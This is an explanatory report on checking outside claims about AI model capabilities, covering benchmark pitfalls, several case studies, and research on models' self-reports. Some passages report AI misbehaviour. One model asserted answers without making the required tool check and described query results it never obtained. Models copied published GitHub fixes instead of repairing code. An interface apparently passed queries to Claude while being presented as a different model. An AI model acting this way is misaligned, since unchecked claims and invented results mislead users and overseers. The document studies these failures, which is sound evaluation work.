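# Checking claims from AI model tests run outside the labs: verification, audits, ethics and privacy

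## What is being claimed, and what does it mean to verify it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. University groups, government institutes, non-profit organisations, journalists and individual subscribers outside these companies also test the models and publish their findings. Most of what they publish amounts to capability claims, which are statements that a named AI model can or cannot do a given kind of task, usually with a score. Verifying a capability claim means finding out whether it is true.

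Making a claim is much easier than checking one. Anyone who pays for access can put a few hundred questions to a model in an afternoon and reach a large audience the same day. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described his routine for reporting flaws in AI models as "write research paper, upload to arXiv" (a public server for papers), according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A checker has to obtain the same model, rebuild the set-up and pay for the run again. If the results differ, somebody must find out why, which the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls "often not a trivial undertaking". The checker also earns less credit, because a confirmed score is hardly newsworthy. There is no settled routine for checking either. The US standards agency NIST wrote in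 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### Three kinds of self-assessment

Much of the demand for outside testing comes from distrust of self-assessment, in which a party judges itself. The term "self-assessment" covers three quite different situations.

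When a company launches a model with a table of scores that its own staff produced, readers have only the company's word for those scores. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe such companies as "grading their own homework" and propose using independent auditors instead.

Researchers who are independent of AI companies can still end up judging their own tests. Suppose one of them writes fifty logic puzzles, runs a model on them, marks the answers and announces that the model cannot reason. The developer was not involved, but the person who wrote the puzzles also decided that they were fair and that the marking was correct.

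A model can also judge itself, as when a user asks a chatbot whether it would give in to pushback and reports the reply as a finding. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. Asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" produced equally good predictions, so the models' answers about themselves showed little private self-knowledge.

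### Evaluation, verification, audit

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that run them. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, running a model through 200 tasks is evaluation, while confirming that a published score of 70% came from that run on that model is verification.

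An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It is meant to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits that combine verification with evaluation. The auditor would have to be an independent third party with deep access to non-public information, and would report how much confidence to place in the findings, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

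All this was written for companies, and one person with a laptop has nothing equivalent to board minutes or staff interviews. But the idea of verification still applies in full, because a tester's score is also a specific claim, and somebody else can examine the prompts, logs and failed attempts behind it.

Reproduction means running the same test again with the same materials, while replication means testing the same claim with new materials or a new design. The National Academies drew much the same distinction after finding that scientific fields use the two terms in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Their committee expected a reproduction to give nearly identical output, in many cases matching bit for bit. Language models often don't meet that standard. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified,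 a collection of 500 software-repair tasks, produced scores that varied by up to 6 percentage points. A checker who gets 66% where the tester reported 70% has therefore not necessarily shown that the reported score was wrong.

### The anatomy of a capability claim

Take an invented claim: "Model M solves 70% of tasks of type T." Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, advises reading such a result "as a sentence, not a scalar", and the full sentence turns out to be long. It might run like this:

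> On 3 March, the version of M that provider P was serving passed 140 of 200 tasks drawn from collection C. M had a web browser, a fixed prompt, an output length limit and one attempt per task. A script compared its answers with a key. M is therefore competent at work of type T, and it beats its predecessor because of its new training.

Each piece can be false while the rest is true.

A claim needs to identify **which model and version** was tested, because two people can in good faith test different systems under the same name. Developers update most major models continuously, and *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that nothing prevents an update between the reported experiment and the attempt to reproduce it. The company that runs the model also matters. Providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one compresses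 it to save money, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

**Which tasks.** Collection C is a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its items are a sample, often not a careful one, of everything "type T" could cover. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that more than a quarter took at least some of their items from whatever was readily available. It gives the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators. The numbers in such an exam are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will cope with larger ones.

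A model can also score too high because its training data or prompt contained test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. The usual defence is a held-out set of benchmark tasks, which the owner keeps secret so that models can't be trained on them and testers can't prepare for them. Executive Gov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* describes a new NIST programme that offers volunteers a comparison on such sequestered data.

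**Which prompts and tools.** The harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model, gives it tools and records its answers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one set of programming tasks under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, a commercial harness. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) starts from the observation that even rewording a question changes the score.

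Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. It is legitimate and often necessary, but a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the model scores 70% on the 200 tasks has fitted the prompt to those tasks. The governments' guidance therefore tells testers to tune on one set of items and report results on another, and describes failing to do so as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

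A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Suppose M has a 26% chance of solving any given task on one try. If the tester allows four independent tries and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − (1 − 0.26)⁴, or about 70%. Both figures are accurate, but they would lead a reader to expect very different products. For the same average, the gain from extra tries is smaller when tasks vary in difficulty, as real ones do. The precision of a score also depends on the number of tasks. If M passes 140 out of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 76%, counting only sampling error. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

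**Who graded.** Verma had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once, then scored the same saved text with three automatic rules for finding the final answer. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%, looking for a number after a set marker gave 87.87%, and a looser pattern-matching rule gave 54.59%. Where no answer key exists, testers often use another AI model as the grader. The claim then also depends on that model's grading, which the tester needs to compare with human marking on at least a sample.

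When a model passes 140 tasks, the claim that it is competent at work of type T is an inference from that result. The strength of the inference depends on construct validity, which is how far a score gives evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than a tenth of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly still report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities.

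The invented claim is that M's new training caused the result, but specialists disagree about how much credit a model usually deserves. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often determines the score more than the model does. Liu and Han object that almost all published comparisons of harnesses use a single run of each combination, so nobody can tell a harness effect from ordinary variation. They tested seven models in three commercial or widely used harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed when they swapped the harness, and the same share changed when they repeated a run with nothing changed.

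Their design is better for this question, but the harness still matters. One of the three harnesses trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another model. All three were also finished products. In an earlier study they cite, a single harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Whoever is right about the average case, a tester who changed the model and the harness together cannot tell which of them produced the gain.

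### When the score is right and the conclusion is wrong

Liu and Han found a clear example in their own early runs. SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from public software projects, so the real fixes are online. With web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects' code, in 71% of their trials. The researchers discarded those runs and turned off network access.

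If they had published instead, the count of passed tasks could have been accurate, and anyone who reran the test with the same web access might well have got a similar number. But the result would not have shown that the models can repair software, because looking up a repair is a different skill. Reproduction doesn't catch this kind of error, since it repeats the flaw. Reading the logs would expose it, as would a replication with new bugs that have no published fix.

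### Claims that a model cannot do something

A claim that a model cannot do a task is harder to establish than a claim that it can, but people tend to accept it with little scrutiny because it sounds cautious. One genuine, checked success is enough to show that a model can do the task at least sometimes, but a model that has failed a hundred times might still succeed with different prompts, better tools or a larger budget.

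A limit on answer length can by itself make a model appear to fail. In another of Verma's experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on the school mathematics problems when the harness stopped each answer after eight tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and 93.18% when it allowed 1,024. Readers would soon suspect the lower figure. The score at 256 tokens was more likely to mislead them, because 51.55% is believable for a mediocre model, but the limit had cut off 59.2% of the answers.

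The same thing happens with frontier models at much larger token budgets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated computer network for a hacking exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested could complete the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens. If scores are still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Scores that have leveled off are better evidence of the model's limit, though *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that the test's own rules can also make scores level off.

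Sometimes a model fails to show an ability only because the tester didn't ask for it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined 300 ordinary outputs from three models and found none that solved a problem by "non-causal" means such as divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. When asked directly for such solutions, the models supplied them in 80% to 87% of trials. A tester who counted only the ordinary outputs could have wrongly reported that the models were unable to produce them.

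Testers can still support a limited claim of inability. On a health benchmark, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget, so a larger budget would not have raised a low score. A tester who raises the budget until the score levels off, tries several prompts and harnesses, and reads the failures can fairly report that the model did not manage the task under those conditions. The conditions need updating for newer models, though. AISI also found that these gain more from extra compute than older ones, so a budget that was ample for last year's model may make this year's look incapable. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could handle hacking tasks that take a human about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could handle tasks that take about four hours.

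## What happened when outside claims about AI models were checked?

Bad questions, repeated attempts and careless grading all affected one claim in a June 2023 paper about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That case and the later ones below show how people check claims. Most of the models are long out of date, so their scores don't reflect what AI can do now.

### A perfect score on MIT questions

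For *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Florin and colleagues collected 4,550 questions with solutions from 30 mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For the main test, they drew 288 questions at random, excluding any that relied on images. GPT-4 both answered the questions and marked the answers. It scored 90% with no special prompting and 93% with few-shot prompting, which puts similar questions and their solutions into the prompt. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the score to 95%, adding self-criticism raised it to 97%, and having GPT-4 also answer in the role of various experts raised it to 100%.

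The paper went online on 15 June 2023 and spread quickly on Twitter. Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, found it the next morning. By their own account, they had doubts about the method within an hour and about the questions within two hours. They could work that quickly because the team had released its data and code, and reading them was enough to raise these doubts.

According to 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023), a Chinese news report on their critique, at least ten of the 288 questions could not be answered from the information supplied. One was a variation on an earlier problem that the dataset left out, and another was a statement with no question. No model should get all of these right, so a perfect score suggested that solutions were leaking into the prompts, that the marking was wrong, or both.

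The students found that the few-shot examples leaked solutions. The code searched the dataset for the questions most similar to the one being tested and pasted them into the prompt with their solutions. Some of these examples matched the test question word for word, so the prompt already contained the solution GPT-4 was supposed to find. The test set also contained 14 duplicates or near-duplicates.

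The marking had a different flaw. The code had GPT-4 answer each question in three expert roles, up to five times in each, for a maximum of 15 attempts. After each attempt, GPT-4 compared the answer with the official solution, and the code stopped once an answer passed. One of the follow-up prompts told the model that its previous answer was incorrect. About 16% of the test was multiple choice, and somebody guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 15 tries about 99% of the time.

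Chowdhuri and colleagues then ran GPT-4 again with plain prompts and began marking the answers by hand. Of the first 96, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. The comparable figure in the paper is 90%, its score for plain prompting, because the students' re-run left out the techniques behind the 100%. The marking was unfinished, and the students warned that they had not yet double-checked the grades, some of which came from volunteers with PhD-level expertise. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* reports an earlier count of 62.5%. The exact score is therefore uncertain, but even if every invalid or mostly correct answer counted as correct, it would be only about 68%.

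On 24 June, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, three MIT professors among the paper's 15 authors, issued a public statement. According to Wccftech (2023), they said that their co-author Iddo Drori had posted the paper "without the consent of many of his co-authors", although he knew of problems that needed correcting first, and that the team did not have permission to use the dataset. Solar-Lezama later told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that MIT instructors had not given permission for the use of their course materials, though Drori had assured him that they had, according to a summary of the interview in iSchools' *News Feature* (2023).

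Drori withdrew the paper the same day. In his withdrawal note, he gave the missing permission to release the data as the reason and did not mention the leaked solutions or the marking, so anyone who reads only the note would not learn that the score was unreliable.

The professors ended their statement with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree," which went further than the evidence. The students had shown that the paper failed to establish its claim, and Chowdhuri added that he was not denying that a language model could pass the courses. A plain-prompt run on 96 questions could not have settled whether one could pass.

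### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, outsiders checked a claim made by a model's own developers. Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, a small New York startup, released Reflection 70B on 5 September and called it "the world's top open-source model". He said it was a version of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, with extra training to notice and correct its own mistakes before answering. Another startup, Glaive AI, supplied the training data, and its founder, Sahil Chaudhary, supplied the benchmark scores. VentureBeat (2024), a technology news site, published the scores as Shumer presented them and later explained that it did not have the time or resources to run its own tests.

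Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran the downloadable version on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. According to VentureBeat, it reported on 7 September that the model scored no better than the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B. The extra training had apparently made the model worse.

Shumer answered that something had gone wrong during the upload. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), he said the public files were a mixture of several models and the copy on the company's own servers performed better. He gave selected testers access to that copy through a private interface. Artificial Analysis tried it and saw impressive results, though still below the announced ones, but said it was "not able to independently verify exactly what we were testing".

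The reservation mattered because a tester using such an interface only sends and receives text, and cannot directly tell which model produced the reply. When Shumer's side uploaded new files, these again did much worse than the private version. Meanwhile, users found signs that the interface was sometimes passing their questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. For instance, the interface's replies left out the word "Claude", and it seemed to split text into tokens differently from Llama. Chaudhary denied having run any other company's model, but said he could not yet explain the behaviour and had been unable to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer.

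Shumer also turned out to have invested in Glaive. At the launch, he had credited its data for the model's success without mentioning the investment. He replied that he had disclosed it previously and that the sum was small. Readers who knew about the investment would have had more reason to wait for independent tests, although an investment doesn't make a score wrong.

Shumer apologised on 10 September, saying that he had got ahead of himself. A Hugging Face employee, clem, in *update the model card to reflect the non-reproducibility of benchmarks*, proposed removing the "top open-source" claim from the model's page on that site, where developers share AI models, and Shumer accepted the edit. Early in October Chaudhary published a post-mortem along with the model files, training data and evaluation code. He blamed a bug in the way his code handled replies from an external service, which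 had inflated some results, chiefly on the two mathematics tests. VentureBeat printed both sets of scores:

| Benchmark | Subject | Announced | Post-mortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 99.2% | 95.22% |
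| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

If these figures are right, the original claim was exaggerated but not invented. Not everyone accepted them. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had worked hard to host the model, pointed out that Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two scores, while at least four had changed. Part of that dispute is over how large a change must be to count. A Reddit user raised the more awkward objection that Chaudhary had had a month in which he could have trained a new model to fit his story. People could test the files published in October, but those tests could not prove what had been running behind the private interface in September.

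Later scores on a public leaderboard did not settle the matter either. *Adding Evaluation Results*, posted to the page for the post-mortem files, lists 59.91% on IFEval and zero on the hardest MATH problems. The tests and settings differed from Chaudhary's. The model does well on other mathematics tests, so the zero may also mean that the grading script could not read its answers, the same kind of fault that sharply lowered Verma's scores.

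Shumer conceded in October that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", but he still believed in the technique. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argued that OpenAI's o1 model, released a week after Reflection, had largely validated the idea of having a model reflect on its reasoning before it answers. That is evidence for the general idea, but not for the scores Shumer published.

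### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple made the opposite kind of claim, about what models cannot do. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in steps. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with the more conventional DeepSeek-V3. With equal computing budgets, the versions without extended reasoning did better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed on hard puzzles, however much computing they used.

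The argument that followed was mostly about two of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. In River Crossing, actor-agent pairs must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

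*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which appeared the same month, objected that long Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. The strength of the objection depends on what a model has to write. At ten tokens per move, a single list of moves for *n* disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. If the model has to repeat the whole list so far at every step, the total is closer to 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)². Under a limit of 64,000 tokens, for example, a single list would fit for up to 12 disks, but the repeated lists would fit for only six. The first version of the comment gave five tokens per move while its formula used ten, a slip that a later version corrected.

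The rebuttal also described a test in which models wrote a short program to generate the moves instead of listing every move. In preliminary experiments, they did well on puzzle sizes that the Apple team had recorded as complete failures. People disagree about what that proves. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it. But a person who can write the program plainly understands the puzzle, and few people would carry out a thousand moves by hand without a mistake. The Apple team had measured whether models can execute a long procedure without error, a narrower ability than the "thinking" in its paper's title.

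Some of the River Crossing puzzles that the Apple team gave to models could not be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition for a solution: either the boat holds at least four people, or the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity. A three-seat boat can therefore carry five pairs across but not six. The Apple team included groups too large for their boats and counted the models' failures on those puzzles as failures to reason.

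The team could have caught this before running any model. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study that uses the same puzzle, gives the number of possible arrangements of people and boat as 2²ⁿ⁺¹ for *n* pairs. For six pairs that is 8,192, and an ordinary computer can search them all in moments and confirm that no solution exists.

Later re-runs gave different results for the two puzzles. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* restricted River Crossing to solvable cases, models handled instances with more than 100 pairs, so the reported collapse on that puzzle came from the test. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in smaller stages. In October 2025, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* used only the Tower of Hanoi,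 because it has a solution at every size. That study allowed 30,000 tokens per answer and no answer reached the limit, so running out of tokens was not the main reason for failure in its runs.

The Apple team's finding that these models broke down on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles held up against a serious objection and in new tests by other people, but the River Crossing result did not hold up. Neither outcome settles whether the models were "thinking", and the Tower of Hanoi finding applies to models from 2025 under the conditions of those tests.

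### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems, and a public website records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". This was an insider's claim about his own company's model, but he made it in a personal post and the checking took place in public.

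Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a published solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post. Within days, Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the episode an embarrassing blunder and wrote that the model had merely taken answers from the internet.

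Liu and Han avoided this mistake by discarding the runs in which models had looked up published fixes. Olson's "merely" is a little harsh, though, because searching scattered mathematical papers is useful work, and GPT-5 had found solutions that the curator of the list had missed. A claim that it had found existing solutions, rather than solved open problems, would have held up.

### How the errors came to light

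| Claim | What exposed the problem | How long it took | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 solved every MIT test question | Reading the questions and code, then a partial re-run | Hours to the first doubts, nine days to withdrawal | Three students, with volunteer markers |
| Reflection 70B was the best open model | Re-tests of the public files | Two days to the first failed re-test, about four weeks to the post-mortem | A testing company, a hosting company and users |
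| Reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles | A solvability condition, then re-runs | Days to the first objections, about four months to the October re-run | Other researchers |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Papers that already existed | Days | The website's curator and other readers |

The easiest checks exposed most of the problems. Checkers could see without running a model that an exam question was missing its data, that a boat was too small or that a proof was already in print. The claimants could have made the same checks before publishing, since reading 288 questions takes a day or two. Only the Reflection 70B claim required re-running a model, because it consisted of scores and there were no logs to read.

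Claims were checked much faster when outsiders had access to the material behind them. The MIT team's errors surfaced within hours because it had shared its work openly. If it had published only the 100% score, the errors might have gone uncorrected for much longer. With Reflection, each new upload or private interface gave testers something different to test, and even the post-mortem did not establish what had been running in September. Critics of the Apple paper had its published test design, but it still took new experiments to find out which half of the result was sound.

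Checking these claims was hardly anyone's job. The students did it out of curiosity. Jin complained publicly about the time, energy and computer chips his company had devoted to a model whose maker had stopped answering him. People like these check a claim because it is famous or annoying, so a modest claim about an obscure model may never be checked.

For the same reason, these cases don't show how often outside claims are wrong. All of them drew wide attention, and three involved a claim that many specialists found hard to believe. If a tester correctly reports an unsurprising score, such as 62%, the test may never be re-run, and a re-run is unlikely to make the news.

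## Can a model's account of itself, or a tester's impression, count as evidence?

Re-running a test takes time and money, whereas asking the model takes seconds. Many informal tests consist only of a question such as "Can you translate Sanskrit verse?" or "Did you do that correctly?" Other testers rely on an impression formed over a few weeks of use. Researchers have compared both models' answers about themselves and testers' impressions with measured results, and often found that they didn't match.

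### Where a model's answer about itself comes from

A language model answers a question about itself the way it answers any other, by generating a likely reply one token at a time. When asked whether it can do a task, it does not try the task first. It also has no record of how it did for other users, unless someone puts one in the prompt. Its training text includes a lot about AI assistants, but most of that was written before the model existed and often describes weaker systems.

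Later training can distort the reply further. Developers adjust models using people's ratings, which rewards answers that people like. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that this sort of training may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

Blandfort and Pawar measured how much such answers reflect the particular model. They tested nine models from six developers, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each of their nine tests covers a range of situations. In the sycophancy test, for instance, the situations are academic subjects, and the test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They recorded the actual rate for each situation, collected predictions of it, and calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions rose and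 fell exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself | Its own measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
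| A different model, acting as analyst | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models | None from the model under test | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, but the models' answers about themselves never beat the alternatives based on the same information. A tester who cannot run a model would do better to look up how similar models behaved than to ask the model about itself.

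The wording of the question also changed the answers. On the tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, but its measured rate varied by subject. Asking models which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour worked better than asking for a rate, with a correlation of 0.22 rather than 0.04.

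Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement. In tests with long sequences of actions, the models saw only the opening situation, so some of their errors may come from the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction.

### Evidence for limited self-knowledge

Models do better when the question is whether they know a particular fact. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put trivia questions to models and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answer. Counting how often the two agree is misleading, because a model that gets 90% of the questions right can reach 90% agreement by always answering yes. The researchers therefore used a measure from psychology:

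d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model answers yes for questions it gets right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it answers yes for questions it gets wrong. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means a yes carries no information, a d′ of about 1 is moderate, and a d′ of 2.5 or more is nearly perfect.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest simple agreement of the three commercial models in the study, at 91%. But calculating from the published figures gives a hit rate of about 97% and a false-alarm rate of about 88%, so it claimed to know most of the answers it got wrong. Its d′ was only 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

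Park and colleagues then tried to train the ability. They made many copies of a model, each with slight random changes. They asked every copy both kinds of question. A copy earned two points for a yes with a correct answer, none for a yes with a wrong answer, and one for any no. They shifted the model towards the copies that scored best and repeated the process. The d′ of Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, rose from 0.29 to 1.02.

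To test whether a model had merely learned to recognise familiar topics, the researchers taught a smaller model facts about invented events, then trained it to judge its own knowledge using only ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts still rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which is good evidence that its claims about what it knew had become linked to what it could recall. However, after training, Qwen2.5 3B still gave wrong answers to about 30% of the questions it claimed to know. The study also covered only factual recall, not whether a model can predict its success at a task with many steps.

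Yamin and colleagues found further evidence in simulated medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, had them choose what to do. If the stated probability captures everything the model draws on, also knowing the chosen action should not help predict the true diagnosis. But suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability and chooses treatment more often for the group that turns out to be ill more often. Its choices would then contain information that its stated probability leaves out. The researchers found some such information, but little in the strongest models, so those models' statements were fairly consistent with their decisions, though both could still be wrong.

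The two sets of results are compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes a single answer in the same pass that could produce a report on it, so training can connect the report to the answer. No single pass contains a rate across many situations. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, predictions improved on the kind of question used in training. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

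A capability claim such as "M solves 70% of tasks of type T" is a rate across many situations, so the less favourable results apply to it, even if the model is fairly good at predicting whether it can answer a single question, such as what the capital of Peru is.

### Answers that skip the check

When a model has tools, a tester may assume that it used them before giving a firm answer. Bronder (2026) tested this in *Why Didn't It Check?* with small artificial puzzles. Each had a table of five candidates and a rule for picking one, but a value that could change the result was missing. The instructions explained that a missing value meant unknown, not false. The model could make one query to get the value, and then had to either name a candidate as "established" or reply that none was established.

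Qwen3-32B, an open model, named an established candidate without having the missing value in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%). Gemma 4, an open model from Google, made the query all 512 times. The behaviour can therefore differ between models, but two models and one style of puzzle are too few to estimate a general rate.

Bronder then returned to each of the 33 conversations at the point of the unsupported answer and supplied the missing value. Qwen withdrew its answer every time the value ruled it out and kept it every time the value supported it, so the model could evidently use the evidence once it had it. A tool response of the same length without the value changed none of the 33 answers, which shows that another turn of conversation was not enough.

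Checking only the final answers would have missed many of these failures. In a separate experiment with 64 puzzles, Qwen gave 21 unsupported answers, and 11 of them happened to be right. Running each prompt only once would have missed others, because in the larger experiment 29 of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported answer did so in only one of two runs.

Bronder counted answers given without a check, not false claims to have run one. In an informal review, he found six cases in which Qwen's working included the likely result of a query it never made. He left these out of his statistics because the records of how he classified them had not survived, so they can't be used to estimate how common false reports are. A tester can catch both problems by reading the harness's log, which shows whether the model made the call and what came back. If a chat product hides its tool calls, the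 tester has to do the check by hand.

A model's reply to "Are you sure?" does not establish whether its first answer was correct, because the model may repeat the answer without new evidence or change it only in response to pushback.

### What developers believed and what they recorded

People can also misjudge AI, even when they are experts working in their own field. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes 246 real tasks on software projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could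 use AI for each task. Most of those who used AI worked with the code editor Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

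The measured times were also self-reported, because the programmers logged their own hours. But recording how long a finished task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. The programmers had to estimate this because none of them did the same task both ways. The team also labelled 143 hours of its screen recordings, covering 29% of the working time, to study how the programmers spent that time.

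*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of much simpler tasks such as arithmetic and short edits, shows where such estimates can go wrong. Its three experiments involved 2,691 people in total. In one, people predicted that a task would take 99 seconds without AI and 43.3 seconds with it. Others who did the tasks took 93.7 and 86.2 seconds. The predictions for unaided work were about right, but AI saved only 7.5 seconds, not the expected 55.7. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds, longer than people had expected the whole task to take with AI. People whom the researchers had assigned to use AI first were afterwards more inclined to overrate its speed, so experience didn't correct the mistake.

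METR's slowdown result is now dated, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it did not apply to other settings or future models. The sample of tasks may also have been skewed. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalled holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

That problem grew in the follow-up. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Allowing AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some programmers refused to take part. METR concluded that its data were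 unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI.

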